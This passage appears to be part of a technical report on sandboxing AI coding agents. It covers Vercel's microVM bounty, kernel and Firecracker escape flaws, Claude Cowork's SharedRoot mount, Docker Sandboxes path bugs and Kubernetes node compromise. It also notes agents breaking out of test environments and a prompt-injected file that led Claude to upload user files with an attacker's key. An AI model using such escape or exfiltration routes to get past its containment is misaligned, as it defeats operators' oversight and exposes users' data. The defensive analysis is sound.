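If they are not, the guest kernel queues a request for the virtual disk in memory that Firecracker can read. Firecracker gets the data from a large file on the host that serves as the disk. The host kernel reads bytes from that file, but the guest kernel handles the directories, file names and permissions inside it.

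This arrangement confines Copy Fail, which spread between containers through a shared page cache, to a single microVM. An attacker could use the flaw to become root and alter cached programs inside that microVM. Several containers in the same microVM would still share its kernel and page cache.

When the test sends data to a server outside the guest, the guest kernel divides it into packets, adds the headers and puts the packets in another queue. The queues follow a standard called virtio, which lets a guest attach instructions for work it leaves to the host. Firecracker writes each packet to a TAP device, a virtual network card on the host. The host kernel then reads the headers, applies any firewall rules, chooses a route and sends the packet through the physical network card.

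So the host's network code has to process data that the guest has written. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can put anything in the packet and its attached instructions, so the host has to check both.

### Start-up time and memory

Amazon's 2020 paper on Firecracker reports that a microVM could start running a customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead. A single host could start up to 150 microVMs per second. Lambda needed fast startup and low memory overhead because it may start a microVM for a job that lasts only a moment.

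The figures describe Firecracker's own overhead with a small guest. They leave out the memory that the guest kernel and its programs use, which can be hundreds of megabytes for a large build, and the time to fetch a project's image and install its dependencies. An operator comparing a microVM with gVisor should therefore measure the whole wait, from the agent's request to the first test, on hosts that don't already have the image.

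### The layers of Vercel Sandbox

Vercel (2026) runs its sandboxes on physical machines rented from Amazon EC2. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM, and the customer's code runs in a Linux container inside it. Vercel provides the container for developers' convenience and does not rely on it for security. Vercel assumes that an attacker has root in the container, controls the guest kernel, and is trying to reach the host or another customer.

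A firewall on the host forms a second boundary. It intercepts outgoing TCP connections and DNS lookups (requests for the address behind a domain name) and checks them against the customer's list of allowed destinations. Because the firewall runs outside the microVM, an attacker with root in the guest can't switch it off. The firewall can also add credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds the credentials itself.

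Vercel considers the firewall as important as the microVM, since an agent can leak data through one unguarded network path without escaping the microVM. The security start-up AIR found such a path that October. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a flaw in how the firewall handled digital certificates could let an agent send data to destinations outside the approved list, though the microVM itself was not breached.

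### The rules of the challenge

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the challenge was a response to incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of test environments, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Vercel's chief technology officer had already told an openly available model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas, and wrote a program to search for flaws automatically.

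The challenge ran on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, from August 18 to September 1, 2026. Vercel set aside $1 million in total. Awards ranged from $1,000 to $50,000 per report, with the top award for access to another customer's data.

Researchers could attack either boundary. They could try to reach the host or another customer's sandbox, or crash someone else's sandbox from their own. They could also try to bypass the firewall or obtain the credentials it added. Vercel did not pay for escapes from the container into the guest, which its design already accounts for. It required a live demonstration and paid nothing for flaws found only by reading code.

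The demonstration rule kept out speculative reports, which AI models can produce in large numbers. It also excluded anyone who had found a real flaw but could not finish a working attack in two weeks. Therefore, although one successful attack was enough to show a flaw, the absence of any would have been weak evidence that the sandbox was secure.

On October 3, Rauch confirmed that the program had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Vercel had promised to publish the techniques and its fixes after the challenge, and Rauch said a full write-up was coming. In his short statement, he didn't give the number of successful reports or the total paid. Cybernews reported that the security researcher Paulos Yibelo had received the maximum of $50,000, and that the award notice described an escape from the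 microVM to the EC2 host with access to other customers' data.

Technical details released in mid-October corrected two errors in the first reports, which had placed the flaw in KVM and said that the researchers had taken over one of Vercel's production hosts.

### What was wrong in the host kernel

Yibelo's firm, pwn.ai, named the flaw PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). It was in the host kernel's IPv4 code.

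Packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the recipient detect damage in transit. To save work, a guest can leave the calculation to the host and attach instructions for where to write the result in the packet. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the kernel did not check these instructions well enough. A malicious guest could make the kernel write the checksum over part of the packet's header after it had already checked that header. The kernel then used the altered header and read past the end of the packet into adjacent host memory, and that data went out with the packet. According to iTnews, Yibelo explained that one part of Linux still relied on the original packet after another part had changed it.

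The bug was in the host Linux kernel's ordinary networking code, not in KVM, Firecracker or Vercel's configuration, so it would have been present under a different virtual machine monitor too. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* warns that this could also expose other types of sandbox.

An attacker first had to be able to run code in a virtual machine, since sending packets to a Linux server over the internet was not enough. Every customer of a service that runs agents' code meets this requirement.

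### Vercel's servers and the laboratory

The researchers showed that they could read the host's memory on Vercel's production service. Gerke reports in *PwnEscape hebelt die Isolation von VMs aus* that, according to Vercel, each packet revealed about 32 bytes. That is very little, but an attacker can send many packets. A host's memory may contain passwords, keys and data from other customers' sandboxes, although the leak alone doesn't let the attacker choose what to read.

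Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the complete takeover happened on the researchers' own machines, and that the tests also crashed one server along with the virtual machines on it. In the laboratory, the team used the flaw to change the host's memory as well as read it. They then took control of the Firecracker process and ran code as root on the host. The code only printed a message to prove that it had worked, and Firecracker kept running afterwards.

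The laboratory setup was easier to attack than a proper production system. According to iTnews, Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 directly as root, without the jailer. With the jailer, code in the Firecracker process would have run under an unprivileged account, with access to few files and a short list of permitted system calls.

It is unclear how much the jailer would have helped. The jailer is designed for an attacker who controls Firecracker but not the kernel, and depends on the host kernel to enforce its restrictions. The researchers could already change some of the kernel's memory before they took over Firecracker. An attacker with enough control over that memory could remove the jailer's restrictions, much as a kernel exploit can remove a container's. The laboratory result doesn't prove that a jailed Firecracker would have been compromised, but operators shouldn't treat the jailer as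 a substitute for the kernel update.

Nobody has publicly confirmed malicious use of PwnEscape. The researchers praised Vercel's handling of the report, according to Desde Linux. The company protected its customers quickly, investigated the flaw independently, and alerted other affected providers.

### The severity scores and AWS's statement

The Linux kernel security team rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8. iTnews attributes the difference to the three companies' assumption that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. Clubic also describes the attacker as having high privileges there.

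The difference matters to a company whose virtual machines run only its own programs, because an intruder would first have to gain those privileges. It matters little for agent sandboxes, because agents often have root so that they can install system packages, and in Vercel's threat model, the attacker controls the whole guest kernel from the start.

AWS said in a bulletin on October 15 that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were not affected and that their customers didn't need to do anything. Vercel's sandboxes run on EC2, but Vercel was responsible for the vulnerable host kernel behind its leak, because a customer who rents a whole physical machine chooses its operating system. The passage of the bulletin that iTnews quotes doesn't explain why Lambda, which also runs on Firecracker, was safe, so other operators of Firecracker can't assume they have the same protection.

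AWS listed Linux versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. The kernel's developers traced the mistake to version 2.6.27, from 2008, and Gerke also lists a corrected release for the newer 7.2 series. Operators should therefore check their distribution's own notice instead of relying on AWS's range.

### Patching and rebooting

Only the provider can fix PwnEscape, by updating the host. Until then, a customer remains exposed even after updating every package in the sandbox.

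Kernel developers accepted a fix on October 8 and added it to the main version of Linux on October 14. The kernel now drops packets whose instructions would put the checksum inside the header. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, called this an additional safeguard. A more thorough check of the instructions that arrive with packets is still to come.

Distributions again released fixes at different times. Debian, Proxmox and Amazon Linux had released corrected kernels by the end of October, while Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on some of theirs. As with Copy Fail, operators then had to reboot their hosts. According to Clubic, the German hosting company Netcup began rebooting its servers. Its competitor Hetzner first installed a temporary filter using eBPF, which can add small checks to a running kernel.

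Many agent sandboxes last only as long as a task, which makes it easier to reboot their hosts. An operator can stop placing new sandboxes on a host, wait for the existing ones to finish, and restart the host. Sandboxes that keep a developer's session open for days need to be saved and moved before the restart.

Operators may have little time to do this. The researchers found PwnEscape in three days with an automated system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent less than $700 on the model. People directed the search and verified the results. After the announcement, Adel Ka, a security specialist at Perplexity AI, rediscovered the flaw in less than two hours. Cybernews reports that Ka had seen only a screenshot of the award and that the word "VirtIO" was enough of a hint for an AI assistant. Yibelo said that rediscovery became much easier once developers were discussing the fix on public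 mailing lists. Even so, announcing a flaw before a fix is available can now reveal much of what others need to find it.

Several security engineers thought the $50,000 award was far too little for a flaw that affected much of the cloud industry, and one claimed criminals would pay $1 million. Vercel had set the amount for a break-in at one company's product. Its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, agreed that this was a poor fit and suggested a common fund for flaws that "impact everybody". Google already pays for escapes from KVM in general, and awarded $250,000 for one that became public that July.

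### Januscape and a flaw in Firecracker

Google's award went to Hyunwoo Kim for Januscape (CVE-2026-53359). Unlike PwnEscape, Januscape was a flaw in KVM itself. It affected hosts with Intel and AMD processors and had been in Linux since version 2.6.36, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026).

The flaw is in KVM's code for shadow page tables. A processor can translate a guest's addresses a second time, but a virtual machine inside another virtual machine needs a third translation. KVM therefore combines two of the translations into one shadow page table, which it has to update whenever the guest changes its own page tables. OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for researchers, describes the flaw as a use-after-free that could let a malicious guest corrupt the host kernel's memory.

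The attacker needed root in the guest and a host that allowed nested virtualization. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attacker could then gain root on the host and control all its guests, or cause a crash that took every guest down. In its *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), Cozystack told operators who couldn't patch immediately to turn off nested virtualization until they had a corrected kernel. This doesn't affect most build jobs, because they don't start virtual machines of their own.

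CVE-2026-5747 was a flaw in Firecracker's optional method of connecting virtual devices through emulated PCI, which is faster than the default. An attacker with root access in the guest could change a device's settings after it had started and make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. This could crash the Firecracker process or possibly let the attacker run code on the host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or a particular configuration of saved microVMs.

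Anthropic reported the flaw, which affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0. AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. No AWS service was affected. Operators were exposed only if they had turned on PCI, and they could turn it off again, though this made disks and networking slower.

| | PwnEscape | Januscape | CVE-2026-5747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Host kernel's IPv4 networking | KVM, in the host kernel | Firecracker's optional PCI support |
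| Condition on the host | Virtio networking | Nested virtualization | PCI turned on |
| Worst result | Root on the host, shown only in a laboratory | Root on the host | Possibly code in the Firecracker process |
| Permanent fix | New host kernel and a reboot | New host kernel and a reboot | New Firecracker version |
| Temporary measure | Filter malformed packets | Turn off nested virtualization | Turn off PCI |

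The jailer helps most against the Firecracker flaw, because an attacker exploiting that flaw would start in the Firecracker process, under an unprivileged account, and would still have to get past the host kernel. Januscape damages the host kernel directly, so the attacker doesn't need to go through Firecracker.

The first two flaws also affect Tencent's argument about physical machines. If an operator runs Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine, the host kernel that PwnEscape attacks is the rented machine's, so an escape would reach the operator's other sandboxes there but not the cloud company's other customers. But this setup requires the cloud company to permit nested virtualization, which Januscape required. On a physical machine, the operator can forbid nesting, but an escape reaches the hardware.

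### Host code within a guest's reach

A separate kernel keeps most of the host's Linux kernel code out of an attacker's reach. The guest kernel handles processes, files, users, namespaces and local sockets for the code in the sandbox. Flaws in those areas, including Copy Fail and the later flaw in Unix sockets, give the attacker control of the guest at most. The guest kernel can provide Unix sockets, so the operator doesn't have to choose between blocking them and letting database tests run, as they would with a container.

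The host still has to run the guest and connect it to the outside, and the code for this remains exposed:

- KVM manages the guest's memory and handles its exits. Januscape was here.
- Firecracker reads the queues that the guest fills for its disk, network card and other devices, as in CVE-2026-5747.
- The host's network code and firewall process the guest's packets. PwnEscape was here, and the jailer doesn't keep packets away from this code.
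- The host's storage code reads and writes the file behind the virtual disk. The guest chooses the contents and the position in the file, but not which host file to open.

This is far less code than a container can reach, and an operator can reduce it further. A sandbox that only compiles downloaded source code doesn't need a network card, since it can return its results through the virtual disk. Without the card, it can't attack the host by sending packets. Most agents, however, need some network access, if only to fetch packages.

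An operator can also limit who is affected by an escape by running sandboxes for only one customer at a time on each host. Code that reaches the host's memory then can't read another customer's data, provided the operator clears the machine between customers and keeps its own credentials off it. This costs more because some hosts will be partly empty, but unlike a patch, it also protects other customers against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

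## Virtual machines on developers' computers: Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes

Vercel's microVMs mainly protect customers from each other. A developer's own computer isn't shared with other customers, but it holds the developer's keys, passwords and unfinished work, and an agent needs some of those files to be useful. Sandboxes for laptops therefore deliberately give the virtual machine access to files on the host.

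Firecracker's virtual disk doesn't suit a developer who wants to edit a project while the agent works on it, because both kernels then need access to the same files. Sandboxes on Macs usually share the files through virtio-fs. The guest kernel sends requests such as "open this file" or "create this link" to a file server on the host, which carries them out with the permissions of the user who started the virtual machine.

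The host's file server limits which directories the guest can request, and the guest kernel controls which of the guest's users can see them. An attacker who becomes root in the guest can override the guest kernel's restrictions but not the host's.

### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It edits documents in folders the user has connected, and writes and runs code. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because its typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

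The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the conversation and ordinary file edits to the host. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the virtual machine now runs only shell commands and the code that Claude writes.

Each session's code runs as a temporary, unprivileged user behind a seccomp filter. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI found that Cowork also mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine, with write access, and named the problem SharedRoot. The Hacker News reports that only the virtual machine's root user could see this mount.

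The researchers became root through pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), a recently disclosed flaw in the guest kernel's code for editing network packets. Using that code normally requires permission to administer the network, but as with Dirty Frag, an ordinary user could get this permission by creating a new user namespace. After the researchers connected one folder and sent one short message, the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. It had the logged-in user's access, including to SSH keys and cloud credentials.

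The host's file server carried out requests that its configuration allowed, and the attack did not break Apple's virtualization software or macOS. Any other flaw that gave root in the guest would therefore have had the same result. Copy Fail, for example, could have worked just as well on a guest kernel that included the faulty module. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that flaws that give root regularly appear in Linux's traffic-control code, and that the guest is therefore always "one bug behind".

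In May, Anthropic had written that the virtual machine mounted the user's workspace and .claude folder and that "nothing else on the host is visible". That was true for the session's ordinary user but not for root. The same article says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the guest kernel and would still work if an attacker had root. If Accomplish AI's account is correct, the restriction to connected folders was not one of those two.

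Accomplish AI recommended a stricter seccomp filter, a ban on unprivileged user namespaces, and an end to automatic loading of kernel modules, all of which make it harder for an attacker to become root. It also recommended sharing only the connected folders. This would help even after an attacker had become root, because the host would refuse requests for anything else. As a minimum, the company suggested mounting the whole file system read-only, but an attacker could then still read the keys.

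### Did Anthropic fix it?

Accomplish AI says that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on a Mac were at risk from SharedRoot, but nobody has confirmed an attack. SOCRadar notes that the researchers demonstrated the escape on their own Mac, and that it required local mode, a vulnerable guest kernel and access to the faulty code.

Press reports conflict on whether Anthropic fixed the flaw. The Hacker News wrote that users were affected before it was "patched", but also that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* refers to users exposed before Anthropic "addressed" the issue, and Techzine refers to users at risk before an "update".

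The accounts are consistent if the update was the version of Cowork that runs tasks on Anthropic's servers by default. That change removed the virtual machine from most users' Macs but did not fix it. People who kept running Cowork locally remained exposed, as The Hacker News and 9to5Mac point out.

Anthropic has since moved more users to the cloud. According to its guide *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new desktop tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run there since October 6, while older local tasks continue on the user's computer. Another guide, *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, still describes a setting for running tasks locally, but it isn't available to users of the new combined chat and Cowork. Neither guide mentions a change to the mount. A version of Claude Desktop for companies that use other cloud platforms still runs code in a local virtual machine, according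 to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*.

With cloud execution, guest root can't override the check on file access. The agent's code runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers and can reach local files only through the desktop app, which checks each request against the connected folders. Malicious code can still damage files in those folders while the app is open. The contents of any file the agent opens also go to Anthropic's servers, so cloud execution doesn't suit work that has to stay on the user's computer.

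### A build in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes also puts each agent session in its own virtual machine, but by default it shares only the current directory. Suppose a developer starts Claude Code this way in a Python project, and the agent has to build a container image and run the tests in it.

Docker starts a microVM with its own Linux kernel and Docker daemon. Docker uses its own virtual machine monitor instead of Firecracker, and this monitor runs on macOS, Windows and Linux. The project appears in the guest at the same path as on the host, and the agent can write to it. The agent has administrator rights in the guest, so it can install system packages without asking.

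When the agent runs `docker build`, the request goes to the daemon in the guest. The daemon downloads the Python base image through a proxy on the host, which checks the destination and can add credentials that never enter the guest. The build steps then run in containers on the guest kernel, and the daemon saves the finished image on the virtual machine's own disk.

The agent starts a test container from that image. The host's Docker daemon has no record of the image or the container. But if the container saves a test report in the project directory, the report immediately appears on the host. Images and installed packages survive a restart of the sandbox. When the developer deletes the sandbox, Docker removes them, but the changes to the project remain.

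Docker timed one build of a blog on a Mac at 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a sandbox, and concluded that the microVM added almost no overhead. Docker on a Mac already runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, so the test compared two virtual machines and doesn't show how much virtualization slows a build. One dependency also expected 4 KB memory pages while the sandbox used 16 KB pages, which caused an apparent build failure that took half an hour to investigate.

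Developers can share less than this. Clone mode shares the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy. A third option, described in Docker's *Workflow patterns*, shares no host directory and keeps the repository inside the sandbox. Developers can also attach extra directories, such as documentation, and mark them read-only.

### Flaws in the shared path

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists twelve vulnerabilities published in 2026, and six of them concern files or sockets that cross between guest and host.

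The most serious flaw was in the virtio-fs server on Macs (CVE-2026-77179). The server could follow a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, out of the shared directory. A malicious guest could then read or change any host file available to the user's account. The outcome resembled SharedRoot, but here the host should have blocked the request. Another flaw (CVE-2026-79994) was a similar mistake with Unix sockets. Docker checked that a socket was in the shared directory, but the guest could swap part of the path before Docker connected.

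The cause of CVE-2026-18171 was closer to that of SharedRoot. When a user attached a directory as read-only, Docker applied that restriction only inside the guest. The host's file server still accepted changes, and code in the sandbox could make them without root. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 were affected.

Copying files has its own risks. Docker's copy command could follow a link that a malicious sandbox had placed in the project and read or write elsewhere on the host (CVE-2026-103916). Wiz's *CVE-2026-17106* describes CopyEscape, a flaw that could make several Docker products overwrite files outside the intended directory when unpacking archives.

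These flaws show that sharing even a single directory requires the host to handle paths and links correctly while a hostile guest is changing them. Docker published the flaws as vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic closed the SharedRoot report as informative, so they don't show that Docker Sandboxes is less secure than Cowork.

Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies often run security software that monitors programs on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

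### SideKernel and its survey

*SideKernel*, an October 2026 paper by Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a microVM sandbox designed to feel like working directly on a Mac. The sandbox is built on Apple's virtualization framework, with a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers and an Ubuntu file system. It currently supports only Claude Code.

Typing `sidekernel` starts a new microVM and shares the current directory with write access. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there, because developers expect a coding agent to work on the current directory. The agent has to request access to a file elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves the request outside the sandbox. A proxy on the host adds Claude's credentials to its requests. The user can block all other network traffic, and only the user can restore it.

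SideKernel also makes any network port that a program opens in the guest available on the Mac. This is convenient for testing a website, but Prasakis lists it as a risk because a malicious agent could offer its own service on the Mac this way. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

The paper evaluates the tools with 23 yes-or-no tests of features such as sharing files and keeping installed packages. It does not measure start-up time, memory use or build speed. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, and three other microVM tools passed 12. Prasakis chose the tests and scored his own product, which he acknowledges as a source of bias. All five tools failed to notify programs in the guest when a file changed on the host, so a tool that reruns tests after each edit may miss changes the developer makes on the Mac.

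Prasakis had first surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. He recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at Georgia Tech. A third worked in security, so he expects sandbox use to be considerably lower among all developers.

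The survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Of the 35 people who said they had never used one, 7 explained that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all 7 had it turned on, 33 of the 68 respondents were running some kind of sandbox. But most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, and the survey didn't check their settings. It is therefore better evidence of why people avoid sandboxes than of how many use them. Of the people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. Current and former users complained most often about networking and having to set everything up again (8 mentions each), followed by sharing files (7).

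### Three ways to share a project

In this example, the agent is again fixing a failing test in a Python project with a C module, and a malicious dependency has become root in the guest. The table applies if file sharing works correctly and the attacker can't break the virtual machine itself.

| What the guest gets | What it can read | What it can change on the host | When its changes can run on the host |
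|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory, with write access | Every project, SSH keys, other credentials stored in files | All of these, and the user's shell and login settings | When the user next opens a terminal or logs in |
| One project folder, with write access | The project, including files Git doesn't track | Source code, build scripts, Git hooks and settings, editor tasks | At the next commit, build or test |
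| A copy of the project | The copy | Nothing directly | After the user accepts the patch and runs the code |

Sharing the home directory with the virtual machine removes most of the protection that a separate kernel provides. An attacker can add a command to the user's shell start-up file, and the Mac will run it the next time a shell starts, even if the user never opens the project again. SharedRoot had a similar effect because, although it exposed the whole file system, it gave only the logged-in user's permissions, and most of that user's valuable files are in the home directory.

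**Sharing one project folder** protects the user's other work, but the attacker can still get code to run on the Mac. The C module is harmless there because the guest compiles it for Linux, but Python files, Git hooks and build scripts work on both systems. The attacker could also use the coding agent's settings. Anthropic received several reports that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and in one case this ran a command chosen by an attacker. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

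The project's contents can also leave through a permitted connection. In a case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork folder contained instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork allowed the transfer because it went to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has since blocked keys other than the session's own.

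**Copying the project in** limits the attacker to changing the copy and the patch that comes out. The patch leaves out Git's hooks and settings, but the user still has to read any changes to tests and build scripts. A compromised guest can also fake its test results, so the user should rerun the tests in a new sandbox before running anything on the Mac.

This protection depends on denying the agent write access to the original repository in every session. Before Docker fixed CVE-2026-121614 in version 0.50.0, an agent with write access could change a Git setting that specifies a program to run. If the user later switched to clone mode, where the agent cannot change that setting, and fetched the agent's work, Git could still run the program on the host.

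Copying the folder is somewhat less convenient than sharing it, because the developer and the agent no longer see each other's edits as they make them. Docker recommends sharing the folder directly when a developer works with the agent step by step. Live sharing offers little benefit when an agent works alone for an hour, and the developer has to review the result anyway.

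## Agent sandboxes on Kubernetes and what an escape exposes in a cluster

A company whose agents work for many customers may need hundreds of sandboxes at once, and many companies run them on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is an orchestrator that places containers on a group of machines, called a cluster, and keeps them running. Each machine, called a node, has its own host kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a sandbox reaches one node first. The damage depends on what else that node runs and which credentials it holds.

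### How Kubernetes starts a sandbox

Kubernetes runs containers in pods. A pod is one or more containers that always run on the same node and share a network address. A coding agent's sandbox is normally one pod.

Suppose a company's software needs a sandbox for the Python repair job. It sends a description of the pod to the API server, which handles all requests to the cluster. The API server is part of the control plane, the programs that manage the cluster and usually run on machines of their own. The scheduler, also part of the control plane, picks a node with enough free memory and processor time. A service on each node, the kubelet, watches for pods assigned to that node. It fetches the passwords and mounts the storage that the new pod needs, then has containerd start the containers, by default with runc.

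By default, the kubelet also puts a service-account token in each container. A service account is an identity for programs, and its token lets code in the pod send requests to the API server. The operator decides which requests each account may make. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns against letting an agent's account run commands in other pods, read secrets or issue tokens, because each of these leads directly to more access to the cluster. If the agent's pod has a token with such permissions, a malicious dependency can attack the rest of the cluster without escaping its container. Compiling and testing code doesn't normally require a token.

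### What root on a node can reach

An attacker who becomes root on a node can get at five kinds of things:

- **Other pods' files and memory.** The attacker can read the source code, environment variables and memory of every container on the node, and alter running programs. Putting the other pods in ordinary virtual machines doesn't protect them, because the host controls its guests' memory.
- **Other pods' secrets and tokens.** Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and the kubelet delivers them to the pods that need them. The attacker can copy these and use the service-account token of any pod on the node.
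- **The kubelet's credentials.** The kubelet identifies itself to the API server with a certificate, which the attacker can use to impersonate the node. Monitoring programs may also send tokens to the kubelet, and a security assessment published by Salesforce found that an attacker on the node could intercept them.
- **The node's cloud identity.** Cloud companies run a metadata service that gives each machine credentials for its cloud account. A node often needs these to download the company's private container images, and they may permit much more.
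- **Mounted storage.** The attacker can read and change any disk attached to the node. If pods on several nodes share a network drive, the damage can spread through it.

If the operator mounts the wrong thing in a pod, an agent can reach some of what an escape would expose without having to escape. containerd treats access to its control socket as equivalent to root, so mounting that socket is as dangerous as mounting Docker's socket.

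### What still protects the other nodes

In Kubernetes 1.6, every kubelet could read all the secrets in the cluster, so one compromised node could expose them all. The Node authorizer now prevents this by letting a kubelet read secrets and storage records only for pods on its own node, according to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*. Another check, NodeRestriction, lets a kubelet change only its own node's record and pods. An attacker with a stolen kubelet certificate therefore can't simply ask the API server for another node's secrets.

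Each kubelet also accepts requests over the network, some of which can run commands in containers. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains that the kubelet by default treats a request without credentials as anonymous instead of rejecting it, so operators should turn off anonymous access and have the kubelet check permissions with the API server. With that check on, a stolen node certificate is not enough to gain access. GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Protect Kubernetes Node Metadata and Kubelet Endpoints* shows a kubelet refusing a request that used its own node's certificate.

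None of this limits the other tokens on the node. Suppose one pod copies passwords from a central vault into the cluster and has permission to read secrets in every namespace. An attacker on its node can use its token to read those secrets, because the API server accepts any request with a valid token for that service account. The risk to the rest of the cluster therefore depends on the permissions of the most powerful service account on the compromised node.

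### An illustration with 1,000 sandboxes

In this example with invented numbers, a company runs 1,000 sandboxes, 25 for each of 40 customers. Each node holds 50 sandboxes, so the company needs 20 nodes. Malicious code in one customer's sandbox escapes and becomes root on its node.

| Arrangement | Nodes | Other sandboxes on the node | Other customers affected | Possible reach beyond the node |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
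| Customers share nodes | 20 | 49 | About 28 | Whatever the sandboxes' own credentials allow |
| Each customer has a dedicated node | 40 | 24 | None | The same, for one customer |
| Customers and cluster services share nodes | 20 | 49 | About 28 | Up to the whole cluster |

If customers share nodes and the scheduler places sandboxes at random, one escape exposes 5% of the sandboxes but affects most of the customers, because the 49 other sandboxes on the node would belong to about 28 of the 39 other customers. The company can reduce the number of customers affected at no extra cost by keeping each customer's sandboxes together. Two customers then fill a node, so an escape affects only one other customer.

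Dedicated nodes protect the other customers as long as the attacker can't get beyond the node. In this example they double the number of nodes, because each customer fills only half of one. Smaller nodes would avoid most of the waste. Operators can reserve nodes with a "taint", which keeps away pods that lack a matching "toleration". The company has to control these settings itself, or a malicious customer could add another customer's toleration to a pod.

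The worst arrangement is to run agents on the same nodes as the cluster's own services. If a service on the compromised node can read all secrets, the attacker can get the credentials for all 1,000 sandboxes. Even a node dedicated to agents has to run a few services, such as network plugins and log collectors. The operator should check what the service accounts for these can do and move all other services to different nodes.

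The table also includes only the sandboxes present at one moment. If each lasts an hour, a full node hosts 1,200 sandboxes in a day, and an attacker who goes unnoticed for that long can steal from all of them. Replacing nodes regularly shortens the time an attacker can spend on each one.

AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends strict network rules and a pod sandbox, such as a microVM, for shared clusters where customers run untrusted code.

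### The Agent Sandbox project

Kubernetes works best with programs that run as many identical copies, but a coding agent's sandbox is a single pod with its own files, and it may be idle for hours. Operators can build one from three standard kinds of Kubernetes object, but doing this for every agent is "an operational nightmare", according to Kubernetes (2026). Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced an open-source alternative called Agent Sandbox, which is now part of the Kubernetes project.

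Agent Sandbox adds a new kind of object, the Sandbox, which describes one pod, its storage and how long it should last. A program called a controller reads the description and creates the pod. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* describes the life cycle:

1. **Running.** The controller creates the pod and gives it any storage it needs.
2. **Suspended.** The controller deletes the pod to free memory but keeps the Sandbox object and its disks. When someone resumes the sandbox, the controller creates a new pod and attaches the same disks.
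3. **Expired.** At a time the operator has chosen, the controller deletes the pod. By default it keeps the Sandbox object and its disks until someone deletes the object.

Only saved files survive when a Kubernetes sandbox is suspended, although the Kubernetes project says sandboxes can resume exactly where they left off. Suspending a sandbox during a test run stops the tests, and any files that a malicious dependency has written to disk remain. A sandbox never expires unless the operator sets a time, so forgotten ones can keep source code and credentials indefinitely.

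Starting a new pod takes about a second, so operators can keep a "warm pool" of sandboxes that are already running and assign one to each new session. By default, sandboxes waiting in the pool keep their old configuration even after the operator fixes a security problem in the template, and the next users receive them. The `Recreate` setting replaces the waiting sandboxes immediately, but neither setting affects sandboxes already in use.

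Agent Sandbox relies on runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers to isolate code, according to its *Overview*. If the operator doesn't choose one, the cluster uses its default runtime, which in most clusters runs the sandbox as an ordinary container on the host kernel.

The operator chooses a pod's runtime with a runtime class, a name that Kubernetes links to an installed runtime. The kubelet passes the choice to containerd, which starts the pod with that runtime instead of runc. The runtime class can also restrict the pod to nodes that have the runtime.

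A pod with the runtime class `gvisor` sends its system calls to gVisor's user-space kernel, while a pod with a Kata class runs in a microVM with its own guest kernel. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata as the strongest boundary for highly untrusted code, but its setup needs nested virtualization, which gVisor does not need. Containers in the same Kata pod share one guest kernel, so operators should not rely on a separate container in the agent's pod to keep a credential from the agent.

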